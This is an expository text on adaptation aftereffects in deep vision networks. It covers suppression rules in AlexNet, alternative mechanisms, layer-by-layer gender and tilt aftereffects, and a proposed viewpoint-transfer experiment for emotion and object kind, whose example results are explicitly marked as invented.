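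Adaptation can also change which image a unit prefers. A unit's tuning curve plots its response against position in a morph series, and the curve's peak marks the preferred face. Subtracting a constant from every response lowers the curve but does not move the peak. Adaptation moves the peak only if it changes the unit's inputs unequally. Suppose a later unit adds the responses of two early units whose tuning curves are bell curves centered at positions 40 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 20. The later unit's peak is at 50. If an adapter at 60 reduces the second early unit's responses to 73% of their original strength and leaves the first unit's unchanged, the later unit's peak moves to about 48.

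The peak in this example moves away from the adapter. It moves toward the adapter if the weakened input was inhibitory and had been lowering the curve on that side. Vinken and colleagues found shifts in both directions, but shifts toward the adapter were more common and occurred for about half of all adapters in the last layers. Recordings from the primary visual cortex also show both, with shifts away from the adapter more common when the test image follows immediately and shifts toward it more common after longer gaps.

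Before this work, many researchers thought that tuning shifts required recurrence, meaning connections through which units in the same layer influence each other over time. AlexNet produced the shifts without such connections, so they are not necessary in principle, though the brain has many of them. *Adaptive Coding Efficiency in Recurrent Cortical Circuits via Gain Control* (Duong, Bredenberg and colleagues, 2023) simulated 255 neurons tuned to different orientations, in which only the gain, the number that multiplies a neuron's input, could adapt. The changes in gain could not move any tuning peaks without recurrence, but with fixed recurrent connections they spread to neighbouring neurons and reproduced the peak shifts and other changes recorded in the visual cortex of cats. Similar effects can arise in a deep network without recurrence and in a shallow one with it, so the effects are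 not enough to tell which arrangement the brain uses.

### Other ways to store the history

Intrinsic suppression keeps one number per unit. Other mechanisms keep the history elsewhere, and each can distort an adaptation experiment in its own way.

| Mechanism | What stores the history | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic suppression | A running average of each unit's responses | The experimenter chooses its strength and speed |
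| Learned recurrence | Activity passed on through trained connections | It may work only under the training conditions, or strengthen responses |
| Divisive normalisation | Recent activity, often pooled over many units | Units that never responded to the adapter may weaken |
| Video prediction | A recurrent state that helps to predict or restore frames | Judgements may shift toward the adapter |
| Updated normalisation statistics | A running mean and variance | The effect may spread across the whole image |
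| Images in a multimodal context | The earlier images themselves | The model may compare the images or imitate a human participant |

Training can shape how a recurrent network's past inputs affect its current response. Vinken and colleagues compared this learned recurrence with intrinsic suppression in a task where adaptation should help. The network had to name a doodle of an apple, car, face, fish or flower hidden in random noise. Just before the doodle, it saw the same noise on its own. If it responded less to the noise the second time, the doodle should stand out.

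The researchers first tried the task on people. Without an adapter, fifteen participants named 59.7% of the doodles correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Seeing the same noise beforehand raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, while seeing different noise gave no such benefit.

They then trained small networks on a sequence of three images: the noise, a blank and the noisy doodle. One type of network had the suppression rule, but this time it learned α and β for each layer. All the β values started at zero, so there was no suppression at first. Training made them positive, particularly in the first two layers. These networks classified 97.9% of new doodles correctly, compared with 74.8% for networks without an adaptation state.

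Recurrent networks did just as well until the noise changed. They got worse when the noise was stronger than in training, and failed badly when the researchers drew it from a different distribution or added a constant to its brightness. The networks with suppression did well under all three changes. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't fully explain this difference. The recurrent network had over a million recurrent weights and the suppression rule had eight parameters, but when Vinken and colleagues built a recurrent network with only eight recurrent parameters, it still failed on new noise. When they gave both types of network 2,240 of these parameters, the one with suppression also got worse on one kind of noise, though it still did better than the recurrent one.

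The third and fourth layers of the large recurrent network responded more strongly to the second of two doodles, whether or not it was a repeat. A network can therefore learn to use its history without learning anything like adaptation, so an experimenter who relied on learned recurrence would have to check for suppression before looking for aftereffects.

It is less certain that the human benefit comes from adaptation. In *Improved sensory representations as a result of temporal adaptation*, Brands and colleagues repeated the task with digits at different contrasts and reported that networks whose units adapt individually matched people better than recurrent networks did. A reviewer objected that the blank between noise and digit lasted only 134 milliseconds, so participants could have noticed which pixels changed. Another pointed out that the comparison between networks relied on inspecting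 graphs, and that some networks were too close to perfect accuracy for a difference to show. The first objection also applies to at least some trials in the doodle experiment, where the blank lasted between 50 and 500 milliseconds.

**Divisive normalisation.** In this mechanism, other activity divides a unit's response instead of being subtracted from it. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, give an equation that for positive inputs amounts to

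rᵢ = zᵢ² / (σ² + Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ²)

where zᵢ is the drive to unit i, the sum runs over a pool of units with weights wᵢⱼ, and σ stops the bottom of the fraction from reaching zero. This equation has no memory. To produce adaptation, a model has to include past activity in the pool or let past activity change the weights. *Adaptation in the visual cortex*, a review, describes a version in which the division is stronger when the present image appears to be statistically related to earlier ones. Chapman and Denison (2025), in *A dynamic spatiotemporal normalization model for continuous vision*, note that existing models with division by activity at other times do not compute their responses in real time, which makes them less plausible as biology.

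The pool can violate an assumption behind adaptation experiments, which is that exposure changes only the mechanisms that responded to the adapter. Suppose σ² is 1 and two units share a pool in which every weight is 1. When only unit 2 is driven, with a drive of 1, it responds at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If an adapter that excites only unit 1 leaves an extra 1 in the pool, unit 2's response falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.33, although unit 2 never responded to the adapter. So a shift in a judgement that depends on unit 2 would not show that unit 2 codes anything about the adapter.

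Brands and colleagues also tested a divisive mechanism and found that its benefits held up better than subtraction's when the noise shifted slightly. One of their reviewers pointed out that their version leaves out the pool, so each unit is divided only by a record of its own past activity. This makes the mechanism much like intrinsic suppression and avoids the difficulty with unit 2.

The division can also be unstable when it takes place in a recurrent circuit, because activity that feeds back on itself may grow or oscillate. Rawat and colleagues proved that their circuit always settles near its normalised response if each main neuron's recurrent excitation comes only from itself. For more general connections, they proved this only for the smallest circuit and relied on simulations for larger ones.

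**Video prediction.** A network trained on video learns to carry information forward because one frame helps it predict or restore the next. This seems more natural than building in fatigue, but the effect can be opposite to that of adaptation. In *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness*, Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka (2026) trained recurrent networks to remove random noise from videos of everyday scenes. They then showed the networks short sequences of striped patches and found that the orientation of the stripes in the restored image shifted toward that of the previous patch.

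Psychologists call this attraction serial dependence, and people show it too. The average peak shift was 1.81 degrees in 100 networks trained with moderate noise and 1.75 degrees in a public set of human data. The shift was larger in networks trained with more noise and not significant in a network trained without noise. Averaging over time makes sense when each frame is unreliable and the scene changes slowly. In an adaptation experiment, however, this attraction would move the boundary away from the adapter, making the boundary shift negative. Higashi and colleagues mention theories in which early stages in the brain adapt away from recent stimuli and a later stage pulls judgements back toward them.

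*A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2018) describes PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame and passes on its errors. Its error units respond strongly when an object appears, less while it stays, and again when it disappears, much like some neurons. Given an unfamiliar sequence of still images, PredNet tends to predict that the last frame will repeat. After it is shown an angry face for a long time, its error units would therefore register how a neutral face differs from an angry one, and a readout of these units might show an ordinary aftereffect. A readout of the units that hold the prediction might show attraction instead. Lotter and colleagues also found larger responses to unexpected images, but this effect isn't adaptation because it appeared only after 800 rounds of training on particular pairs, which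 changes the weights.

**Updated normalisation statistics.** Many image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each unit's input and divides by a standard deviation. These statistics normally stay fixed after training, but an experimenter could keep updating them with recent images. If a unit responded strongly to the adapter, its mean would rise, so more would be subtracted from its input and its response to the test image would fall.

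Convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position in the image, and one mean usually covers all those positions. An adapter in the top left corner would therefore alter responses in the bottom right. Because this transfer across positions would be built in, the position control would no longer test what the network had learned. Updating the variance is also risky. If the adapter is a single still image, some inputs hardly vary, and dividing by a very small number greatly amplifies the next change.

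A multimodal model accepts text and images together, and its output can depend on everything in its context, meaning the material supplied so far in a conversation. An experimenter could show it a series of angry faces and then ask about a neutral one. Because the earlier faces are still part of the input, the model's weights stay fixed and its units need no adaptation state.

A shift in its answers would be hard to interpret. The model might describe the neutral face as calm compared with the others, as a person might after reading about mansions. It may also have learned from psychology texts what participants in such experiments say. One check would be to replace the angry faces with written descriptions of them. If the answers shifted just as much, image processing would probably not be the cause. Some models encode each image separately before combining it with the text. In these models,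 the earlier faces can't affect the encoder's activations for the neutral face, so any shift must arise at a later stage.

### The objection that the experimenter installs the effect

When psychologists find an aftereffect in people, they learn that something in the visual system has adapted. In a network with intrinsic suppression, the experimenter already knows that every active unit adapts, because the suppression rule makes it, so a shift in judgements is hardly surprising. A network with random, untrained weights would also have units that respond to an angry face, and a readout trained on them would probably show some shift after those units weakened. The slogan "if it adapts, it's there" is therefore of no use if "adapts" means only that an aftereffect exists.

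The doodle networks are a partial answer, since their suppression came from training and wasn't built in. But Vinken and colleagues supplied the formula and designed a task that rewarded suppressing the previous image. The result shows that suppression can be useful, not that networks trained to recognise ordinary photographs would develop it.

A better answer is that the rule contains no information about faces, emotions or kinds. It applies equally to a unit that detects edges and one that helps to recognise dogs. If adapting to one angry face affects judgements of a very different angry face but not of an equally different surprised one, the rule alone can't explain the contrast. The cause must lie in the weights, which determine which units the images share and how suppression passes between layers. So the useful evidence is the pattern of the aftereffect: which adapters affect which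 test images, with what relative strength, and in which layers.

The pattern depends partly on the rule. A large β can silence weakly driven units and so change which images appear to share a mechanism. Vinken and colleagues lowered β from 0.7 to 0.1 to match the size of the human benefit with doodles in the original AlexNet, so the absolute size of an effect means little. An experimenter should therefore repeat the measurements with several values of α and β, with both subtractive and divisive rules, and with untrained weights. A pattern that persists across these rules but disappears without training most likely reflects what the network has learned.

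Installing the mechanism also makes a failed transfer easier to interpret. When an aftereffect fails to transfer in people, the stage that represents the property may adapt too little for anyone to detect. In a network, the experimenter can check every unit's adaptation state and increase β in the relevant layer to see whether the aftereffect then transfers.

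## Measuring an aftereffect layer by layer

Vinken and colleagues used their adapting version of AlexNet to repeat a standard psychology experiment, in which exposure to a male face makes the next face look more female. They found the same aftereffect in the network when they measured each layer separately. It was already present in the first layer, whose units detect little more than edges and patches of colour. A shift in judgements of gender is therefore not enough to show that a layer represents gender.

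### The procedure

The morph series consisted of 101 faces, from an average male face at 0 to an average female face at 100. AlexNet had learned to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and nobody had trained it to judge gender. It has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, whose units each respond to a limited patch of the image. Two fully connected layers follow, fc6 and fc7, in which every unit receives input from the whole of the previous layer. The researchers tested each of these seven layers as follows:

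1. They showed every face to the unadapted network and recorded the layer's activations.
2. They used those activations to train a logistic readout to tell male from female faces.
3. They showed the network an adapter for 100 time steps, a plain grey image for 10, and then a test face.
4. They passed the activations for the test face to the same readout without retraining it, and did this for every face in the series.
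5. They fitted one psychometric curve to the probabilities from before adaptation and another to those from after it, and compared the two boundaries.

In every layer, the fitted curves explained an average of at least 99% of the variation in the readout's probabilities (R² ≥ 0.99). Changing the number of time steps gave similar results.

### Why the readout must not change

If the researchers had retrained the readout after adaptation, the aftereffect would have disappeared. In the earlier example of two groups of cells, adaptation cut group A's responses to 72% of their former strength, and the boundary moved from 50 to 58. A readout retrained on the weakened responses with the correct labels could raise its weight on A from 1 to 1/0.72, or about 1.39. The boundary would return to 50, and the experimenter would record no aftereffect even though group A had adapted.

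Models of human aftereffects usually assume that later stages of the brain interpret responses as if nothing had adapted. Zhao, Seriès and colleagues (2011), in *Similar neural adaptation mechanisms underlying face gender and tilt aftereffects*, simulated neurons that each respond best to one orientation and weakened those that responded most to the adapter. The model's estimate was the orientation most likely to have produced the responses if no neuron had adapted. After adaptation to a tilt of 15 degrees, its estimate for a tilt of 3.3 degrees was vertical. The assumption of an unadapted readout is a hypothesis about people, but an experimenter can make it true of a network by leaving the readout unchanged.

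### What happened to the boundary

In fc7, adapting to the male endpoint moved the boundary from about 50 to about 20. A face at 20 is mostly male, but the readout now gave it an even chance of being female. Gao and colleagues found shifts of only 12 or 13 steps in people with a similar series, but the size of the network's shift depends on how strong the experimenter makes the suppression.

The neutral face at 50 did not move the boundary when it served as the adapter. It did make the fc7 curve steeper, raising the slope from 0.077 to 0.099. If these slopes are the k of the logistic formula, a face at 70 went from an 82% chance of counting as female to 88%, while a face at 30 went from 18% to 12%. Both faces moved away from the adapter. The effect was mostly larger in later layers:

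| Layer | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in slope after the neutral adapter | −3% | +11% | +9% | +12% | +16% | +31% | +29% |

This bears on the dispute about whether the brain codes faces relative to an average. In one version of average-based coding, exposure moves the average toward the adapter, so adapting to the average face should change nothing. The network's results contradict that prediction, and so does Jeffery and colleagues' finding that adapting to the average narrowed the range of faces people accepted as average. But the network shows only that suppression can produce a steeper curve without a stored average, not that the brain works this way.

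The researchers also measured discriminability, or how well the activations distinguish neighbouring faces. They fitted a linear formula that estimated a face's position in the series from the unadapted activations, then applied it to the adapted ones. If the estimate rises by 1 from one face to the next before adaptation and by 1.2 afterwards, discriminability has risen by a factor of 1.2. In fc7, discriminability rose for faces close to the adapter and fell for faces further away. Vinken and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people also became better at judging the gender of faces close to the adapter.

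### Response size and tuning

Adaptation can reduce a unit's average response and can also change the shape of its tuning curve. The researchers separated these effects by rescaling each unit's activations. To keep only the change in average response, they multiplied the original tuning curve by a constant so that its mean matched the mean after adaptation. To keep only the change in shape, they multiplied the adapted curve by a constant so that its mean returned to the original value. The table shows both operations on a unit with invented responses.

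| Position of the face | 0 | 50 | 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| After adaptation | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Change in size only | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Change in tuning only | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Changes in size alone moved the gender boundary further than the full model did, while changes in tuning alone moved it less. In some earlier models, the boundary could shift toward the adapter only if the tuning curves did too, but this result shows that the tuning curves don't have to.

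Discriminability gave the opposite result. It improved near the adapter only when the researchers kept the changes in tuning. Changes in size alone improved it for the faces furthest from the adapter, which is not what happened in the full model. (In this analysis, "tuning" covers more than a moved peak. The unit in the table has only had 10 subtracted from every response, and its tuning still counts as changed.)

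### Why even the first layer shows an aftereffect

A short calculation explains why the boundary moves as soon as a layer adapts. Let rᵢ(x) be the response of unit i to face x before adaptation, and let wᵢ be the readout's weight on that unit. Suppose that the readout has no constant term and answers "female" whenever

z(x) = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(x)

is positive. Suppose also that only this layer adapts and that the grey image does not activate its units. With the settings that Vinken and colleagues used, 100 steps of adapter A and 10 steps of grey leave enough suppression to subtract about 0.27rᵢ(A) from unit i's next response. As long as no unit falls silent, the readout's total for a test face becomes

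z(x) − 0.27z(A)

If z rises evenly along the series, the boundary moves 27% of the way from 50 to the adapter. Adapting to the male endpoint moves it 13.5 steps, to 36.5, and adapting to the neutral face doesn't move it.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the units encode, so it would work equally well if the network's weights were random or if each unit copied the brightness of one pixel. The predicted shift is very close to the one Gao and colleagues measured in people, but this is a coincidence, so a shift of realistic size proves little.

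The readout can use local features to tell male from female faces. Zhao and colleagues point out that the shapes of the eyes, mouth and outline all vary along a male–female series, as does the brightness of the skin. These features stay in nearly the same places throughout the series, so a readout can give large weights to units that detect, for example, a darker patch where the brows are. The series has only 101 faces, while conv5 has 43,264 units and even fc7 had 556 that responded to the faces. With so many weights and so few examples, a linear classifier can usually find some combination that works. The readout learned to classify these 101 images, and what it learned may have little to do with gender in other faces.

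The aftereffect in conv1 is therefore comparable to the one Xu and colleagues produced in people with a single curved line. Adaptation to local features is enough to change a judgement about a high-level property.

### Letting one layer adapt at a time

Vinken and colleagues also built versions of the network in which only one layer had suppression. The boundary shift always began in that layer. Improved discrimination near the adapter and shifts in the peaks of tuning curves began only in the next layer.

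The calculation accounts for much of this pattern. Within the adapting layer, suppression subtracts the same amount from z for every test face, which moves the curve sideways without making it steeper. This is consistent with conv1's slope, which fell by only 3%. Suppression can also silence units that responded strongly to the adapter but respond weakly to a distant test face, so they no longer help tell faces apart. This would explain why discrimination far from the adapter got worse within the adapting layer. Discrimination can improve only once the next layer processes the altered responses.

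The aftereffect grew from layer to layer only when several layers had suppression. This is consistent with the 30-step shift in fc7, which is more than twice the shift calculated for one adapting layer.

An experimenter can use the same technique to look for inherited aftereffects. If only conv1 adapts and the fc7 boundary still moves, fc7 has inherited the whole shift, whereas any shift that appears when only fc7 adapts begins in fc7 itself. The shifts from separate layers may not add up to the shift in the full network, because suppression in one layer changes how strongly the next layer responds and so how much it adapts. Adapting one layer at a time also shows where the suppression occurred but not what the suppressed units respond to, so a shift that begins in fc7 could still come from units that respond to a darker brow.

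### Untrained networks and new faces

The calculation predicts that the boundary will also move in an untrained network, so only differences between the trained and untrained networks can be evidence about learning. Vinken and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two networks for gender.

The comparison matters because an untrained network can be sensitive to properties that seem to require learning. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* describes an untrained network that is sensitive to the number of dots in an image. Its filters respond to contrast between a small area and its surroundings, and its units divide one another's responses. Someone who tested only a trained network and found an aftereffect of number might conclude that training had created a representation of number, when the architecture alone could produce much of it.

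The readout also needs to be tested on faces it was not trained on. One could train it on photographs of several hundred men and women with different hair, skin and lighting, check its accuracy on photographs of other people, and only then apply it to the morph series. A readout of conv1 would probably do badly on new people. If it did, its boundary on the morph series would not be a boundary for gender, and a shift in that boundary would not be evidence of a gender aftereffect. If a readout of fc7 did well, a shift in its output would at least involve something that distinguishes men from women in general.

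Zhao and colleagues used a related control with people. They divided photographs of 150 men and 150 women into groups of 240 and 60, and made a separate morph series from each group's averages. Two observers adapted to faces from the smaller group and judged faces from the larger one. Their aftereffects were similar to those of observers who saw a single series.

This control is weaker than it sounds. Averages of many faces look alike, as the researchers note, so the local differences between the average man and the average woman were probably similar in both groups. Another observer saw test faces at half the adapter's width and height and had a smaller aftereffect, but nobody completed both versions, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated. Individual faces would make a better test than averages. A change of view is an even stricter test. Davidenko, Witthoft and Winawer found in *Transfer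 of gender aftereffects in face silhouettes reveals face-specific mechanisms* that people's gender aftereffects carry over between profile silhouettes and front-view photographs.

The problem shown by the calculation remains even if the readout works on new people. If the adapter and test face activate almost the same units, suppressing those units will move the boundary whatever they encode. This is likely for faces from one morph series because they are very similar. The result is more informative when the two images activate mostly different units in the early layers, because suppressing a unit has no effect on a test image that doesn't activate it.

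### Tilt

Vinken and colleagues ran the same procedure with striped patches tilted from −90 degrees (left) to 90 degrees (right). An adapter tilted 29 degrees to the right moved the boundary in conv5 10 degrees to the right, so the readout treated a patch at that tilt as vertical. A vertical adapter did not move the boundary, and discrimination improved near the adapter, as it had with faces.

The researchers left out fc6 and fc7 because patches tilted 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right produced nearly the same activations in those layers. AlexNet's training had included mirror images of its photographs, which probably made it insensitive to the difference. The test only makes sense if a layer distinguishes the two tilt directions before adaptation, so an experimenter should always check the readout's accuracy first. Otherwise, the missing information in fc7 could be mistaken for a failure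 to adapt.

Tilt and gender produced similar aftereffects in the network, even though tilt is a low-level property. Zhao and colleagues measured both in people using the same procedure and also found similar aftereffects. As the adapters moved further from vertical or from the neutral face, the aftereffect first grew and then shrank. Adaptation to gender and to tilt may therefore follow similar rules, and experimenters can't use the shape of this curve to determine which level of vision has adapted.

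The curve suggests another test for networks. The human gender aftereffect was significantly larger when the adapter's distance from neutral was 1.5 times the average male–female difference than when it was 2.5 times. The endpoints in the network experiment were only half that difference from neutral, so it could not have revealed such a decline. The calculation for a single layer predicts that the shift will keep growing in proportion to the adapter's distance, at least until units begin to stop responding. Extending the series to more distant adapters would show whether the network's aftereffect changes with distance as it does in people. A match in that pattern would be better evidence of similarity than a match in size at one distance.

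### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of the face-gender experiment in another architecture. Researchers have reused the suppression rule, but mainly to study how well networks recognise objects. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* applies it, with the same two constants, to a network that also has recurrent connections. The paper includes a version in which each unit adapts at two speeds, chosen to match the original rule over short periods but suppress responses less over longer ones. *Temporal adaptation aids object recognition in deep convolutional neural networks*, a preprint, compares four adaptation mechanisms on images with noise or hidden parts and on the detection of new objects. Neither task requires a category boundary.

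Broader comparisons between networks and human vision have mostly used single images. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested 32 networks for 15 properties of human or monkey vision, none of which was an aftereffect. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on networks, proposes using a trained readout of orientation to test for the tilt illusion, in which tilted lines around a target make it look tilted the other way. The lines and the target appear together, so the network needs no memory of earlier images.

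A result from Rajesh and colleagues suggests testing a face-trained network next. People readily notice when the eyes and mouth of an upright face have been turned upside down, but they are much less likely to notice when the whole face is inverted. Rajesh and colleagues found this effect in networks trained on faces but not in those trained on objects or scenes. AlexNet was trained on objects, so a face-trained network might show a different profile of gender aftereffects across its layers. Nobody appears to have published a boundary shift for facial expression or for kind in any image network.

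## Running the viewpoint test on a network

Vinken and colleagues used a single morph series in their gender experiment and did not report changing the viewpoint. A limited literature search found no experiment that measured an aftereffect across viewpoints in a network for emotion, identity or kind, though it did not specifically target work on kind. *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* reuses the suppression rule in a much weaker form (β = 0.06), but it studies how quickly different stages of vision process information.

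The viewpoint test for networks is only a design so far, and the results in the examples below are invented. But researchers have measured how much a network's activations reveal about expression and viewpoint, and their findings help in choosing which networks, layers and angles to test.

### Expression and viewpoint in face networks

Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021), in *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, tested whether a network trained to tell people apart discards expression, which can change while a person's identity stays the same. The network had been trained on about 5.7 million images of faces. They gave it photographs of 58 actors, each posing seven expressions, seen from the front and turned 45 and 90 degrees to either side. They then trained linear readouts of the layer just before the network's output, each on photographs from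 one angle, and tested whether each readout could classify the expressions of a person left out of its training, seen from the other angles.

The readouts recognised 76.8% of happy faces and 42.0% of fearful ones, with the other expressions in between. Guessing would have been right 14.3% of the time. The readouts did about equally well at every angle, so at least some of the information about expression must take a similar form in different views.

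The same layer also carries much information about viewpoint. Photographs of one person fell into two groups, one with the front and 45-degree views and the other with the profiles. Changing the viewpoint altered the activations more than changing the expression did. Colón and colleagues cite earlier findings that face networks retain information about viewpoint and lighting (Parde and colleagues) and about a person's sex (Hill and colleagues). *Revisiting Marr in Face* (2024) describes a method that recovers depth, surface colour, lighting and camera angle from a face network's intermediate activations.

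*Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* examines the network layers that best match recordings from face-selective areas of the human brain. Removing the background or colour from a picture did not significantly change the activations in those layers, but other changes did, even when they preserved the person's identity. The paper concludes that these layers depend on how a face looks in a particular picture, not on a view-independent identity. An aftereffect in such a layer could well be specific to one view.

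Individual units can also prefer particular expressions. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, found such units in VGG-Face, another network trained only on identity, and their pattern of confusions between expressions was much like people's. These units are obvious candidates for testing adaptation to emotion, but a unit that prefers angry faces may do so only when the faces are seen from the front.

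The most useful results for planning a viewpoint test come from Schwartz, O’Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, because they compared several stages of each network. They used a small network with a first layer followed by three blocks of layers. They trained copies of it to recognise identity, expression or types of land, and left others untrained. For each stage, they trained a readout of expression on two of three views (front, 45 degrees left and 45 degrees right) and tested it on the third. The table gives the readout's average accuracy. Guessing would again give about 14%.

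| Network | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on identity | 17.6% | 16.7% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
| Trained on expression | 17.2% | 17.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| Trained on land images | 15.9% | 16.0% | 23.5% | 33.0% |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 16.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

A readout of the raw pixels scored 20.4%, better than readouts of the first two stages of any network. Information about expression that carries over to a new view therefore appears late and depends on training. If aftereffects follow the same pattern, they should transfer across views only in the last block or two.

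The network trained on land images reached 33% without training on any faces. Much of the ability to recognise expression across views may therefore come from general visual training. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) similarly reports that networks first trained on objects can learn to identify faces and, like people, are less accurate when the faces are upside down. If a face network shows an aftereffect across views, the experimenter should repeat the test on an object network before attributing the result to training on faces.

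Most of these networks are convolutional. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and each layer combines information from all the patches. Rajesh and colleagues tested both types. Only plain transformers came close to matching people's greater sensitivity to the overall shape of an image than to its local parts. People are also much more sensitive to changes in three-dimensional shape than to similar changes in a flat pattern. Networks of both types showed little of this difference when trained on objects, but some trained on faces or scenes did show it, which is another reason to begin with a face network.

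Transformers also raise a practical problem because many of their activations are negative, and the suppression rule assumes that none are. The experimenter would have to choose which units adapt and check that another choice gives similar results. One could also run the test on the image encoder of a multimodal model, which is often a transformer. But such encoders often learn from captions, so the word "smiling" may have helped shape how they encode a smile, which could not happen in a network trained only on identity.

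### The design for emotion

The experiment needs faces that differ in viewpoint while everything else stays under control, so computer-generated heads are more suitable than photographs. One version would work as follows:

1. Build 50 three-dimensional heads that differ in shape, skin and hair. Give each a happy and an angry expression, and change one into the other in equal steps to make a series of 21 expressions from 0 (happy) to 100 (angry).
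2. Make a picture of every expression at six angles: 60 and 30 degrees to the left, straight ahead, and 30, 60 and 90 degrees to the right.
3. With suppression switched off, train a happy–angry readout for each layer on 40 of the heads at all six angles, then fix it.
4. Test the readout on the other ten heads and measure the baseline boundary at each angle. Leave out any layer and angle at which it can't tell happy from angry.
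5. Switch suppression on. Show the happy or angry endpoint of one of the ten heads at one angle for 100 time steps, then a grey image for 10, then a test face.
6. Find the boundary after happy adapters and after angry ones. Half the distance between them is the boundary shift.
7. Calculate each layer's transfer ratio for each change of viewpoint, taking the matched shift at the test face's viewpoint.

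Changing the three-dimensional shape ensures that position 50 is the same expression at every angle. Morphing photographs instead might produce slightly different expressions at the middle of the frontal and profile series, which would make the boundaries hard to compare.

The ten heads serve as both adapters and test faces, so some pairs show the same person and others show different people. Each head has two expressions and six angles as an adapter, and 21 expressions and six angles as a test face. This gives 120 adapters and 1,260 test faces, or 151,200 pairs, which is far more than a person could judge, but a computer can easily run them all. The experimenter can save the network's adaptation states after the grey image and restore them before each test face, so no test face affects the next one.

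The wide range of angles helps to distinguish broad view tuning from the mixture described earlier. For example, a face turned 30 degrees left and a full right profile are 120 degrees apart. At that difference, with the same settings as before, the transfer ratio would be 0.11 for broad tuning and 0.30 for the mixture.

A readout trained only on frontal faces might fail on profiles, and the experimenter could mistake that failure for a lack of adaptation. Training the readout on every view prevents this mistake, but it can also produce misleading transfer. Suppose that a unit responds strongly to angry faces turned left, and weakly but steadily to all other faces. The readout gives this unit a positive weight for anger because it helps with faces turned left. An angry adapter turned left then suppresses the unit, which lowers its steady response to faces turned right, so the readout's anger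 score drops for those faces too. The aftereffect transfers across views even though the unit's response to faces turned right doesn't depend on their expression.

The experimenter can check for this by training a second set of readouts, one for each view. The readout for faces turned right would give the unit a weight close to zero, so this spurious aftereffect would disappear. An aftereffect that appears with both sets of readouts is more convincing.

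### An early layer and a late layer

The results below are invented and use frontal test faces. The baseline boundary is 50 in both layers, and the turned adapters face 60 degrees to the right.

| Adapter | Measure | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, frontal | Boundary after happy / angry | 40 / 60 | 38 / 62 |
| | Boundary shift | 10 | 12 |
| Same person, turned | Boundary after happy / angry | 49 / 51 | 41 / 59 |
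| | Boundary shift | 1 | 9 |
| | Transfer ratio | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Different person, turned | Boundary after happy / angry | 50 / 50 | 44 / 56 |
| | Boundary shift | 0 | 6 |
| | Transfer ratio | 0 | 0.50 |

The two layers have similar aftereffects when the adapter and test face match, so an experiment with a single view would hardly distinguish them. Rotating the adapter face almost eliminates the early layer's aftereffect. The late layer keeps three-quarters of its aftereffect, and half when the person changes as well.

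The late layer may inherit some of its matched aftereffect from earlier layers. Suppose that with adaptation limited to the late layer, its shift is 10 steps when the views match and 9 when they differ, a ratio of 0.90. Adaptation in the earlier layers would then have added about two steps to the matched shift and none to the other, lowering the ratio to 0.75.

A ratio of 0.75 doesn't establish that the late layer represents emotion. Several features of networks, and of faces, could produce it.

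### Repeating the experiment for kind

For kind, the morph series could run from a dog to a cat. The experimenter would build three-dimensional models of several dogs and cats, then change one dog's shape and fur into one cat's in equal steps. The six angles, the grey image and the fixed readout would be the same as for emotion. The experimenter would train the readout on other dogs and cats and confirm that it classifies unfamiliar breeds correctly before starting the adaptation experiment.

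Changing the breed corresponds to changing the person. A pug is a dog with a short muzzle, so it helps separate the effect of species from that of muzzle length. If the network adapts to muzzle length, a pug should shift the boundary in the same direction as a cat does. If it adapts to something dogs have in common, a pug should have the same effect as a greyhound. A long-muzzled cat provides the opposite test.

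ImageNet has separate labels for more than a hundred breeds of dog but none for dogs in general, so a network trained on it learns to tell breeds apart without being taught that they belong together. If adapting to a greyhound still shifts the network's judgements of a pug–cat series toward "cat", the network has grouped the breeds anyway, although the grouping might be based on fur texture or some other shared feature.

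Checking the readout is especially important for objects. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, report that the accuracy of object networks drops sharply when an object is seen from even a slightly unusual angle. The toolbox *MindSet* includes pictures of objects with viewing angles that vary in controlled steps, both horizontally and vertically. An experimenter could use these to find suitable angles before building any animals.

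A network trained only on human faces is a useful comparison. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) tested one, FaceNet, with pictures of animal faces and found that its activations preserved information about the animals' appearance until approximately the last layer. FaceNet was never trained on dogs or cats, so if it showed as much transfer across views as an object network, the likely cause would be the animals' general appearance.

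### Position and mirror images

A convolutional layer contains a copy of each detector for every position in the image. In the network that Vinken and colleagues built, each copy has its own adaptation state, so adapting a detector on the left does not suppress its copy on the right. But many networks later average the outputs of all the copies into one number. If the unit that holds this average adapts, the aftereffect will transfer to every position, even if the unit only detects diagonal edges.

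Averaging over positions also affects the viewpoint test. When a head turns, much of the change in the picture is features moving sideways, and averaging removes that change. Transfer across positions may be easier in a network that averages this way than in the brain, where Xu and colleagues' expression aftereffect disappeared after a small change in position.

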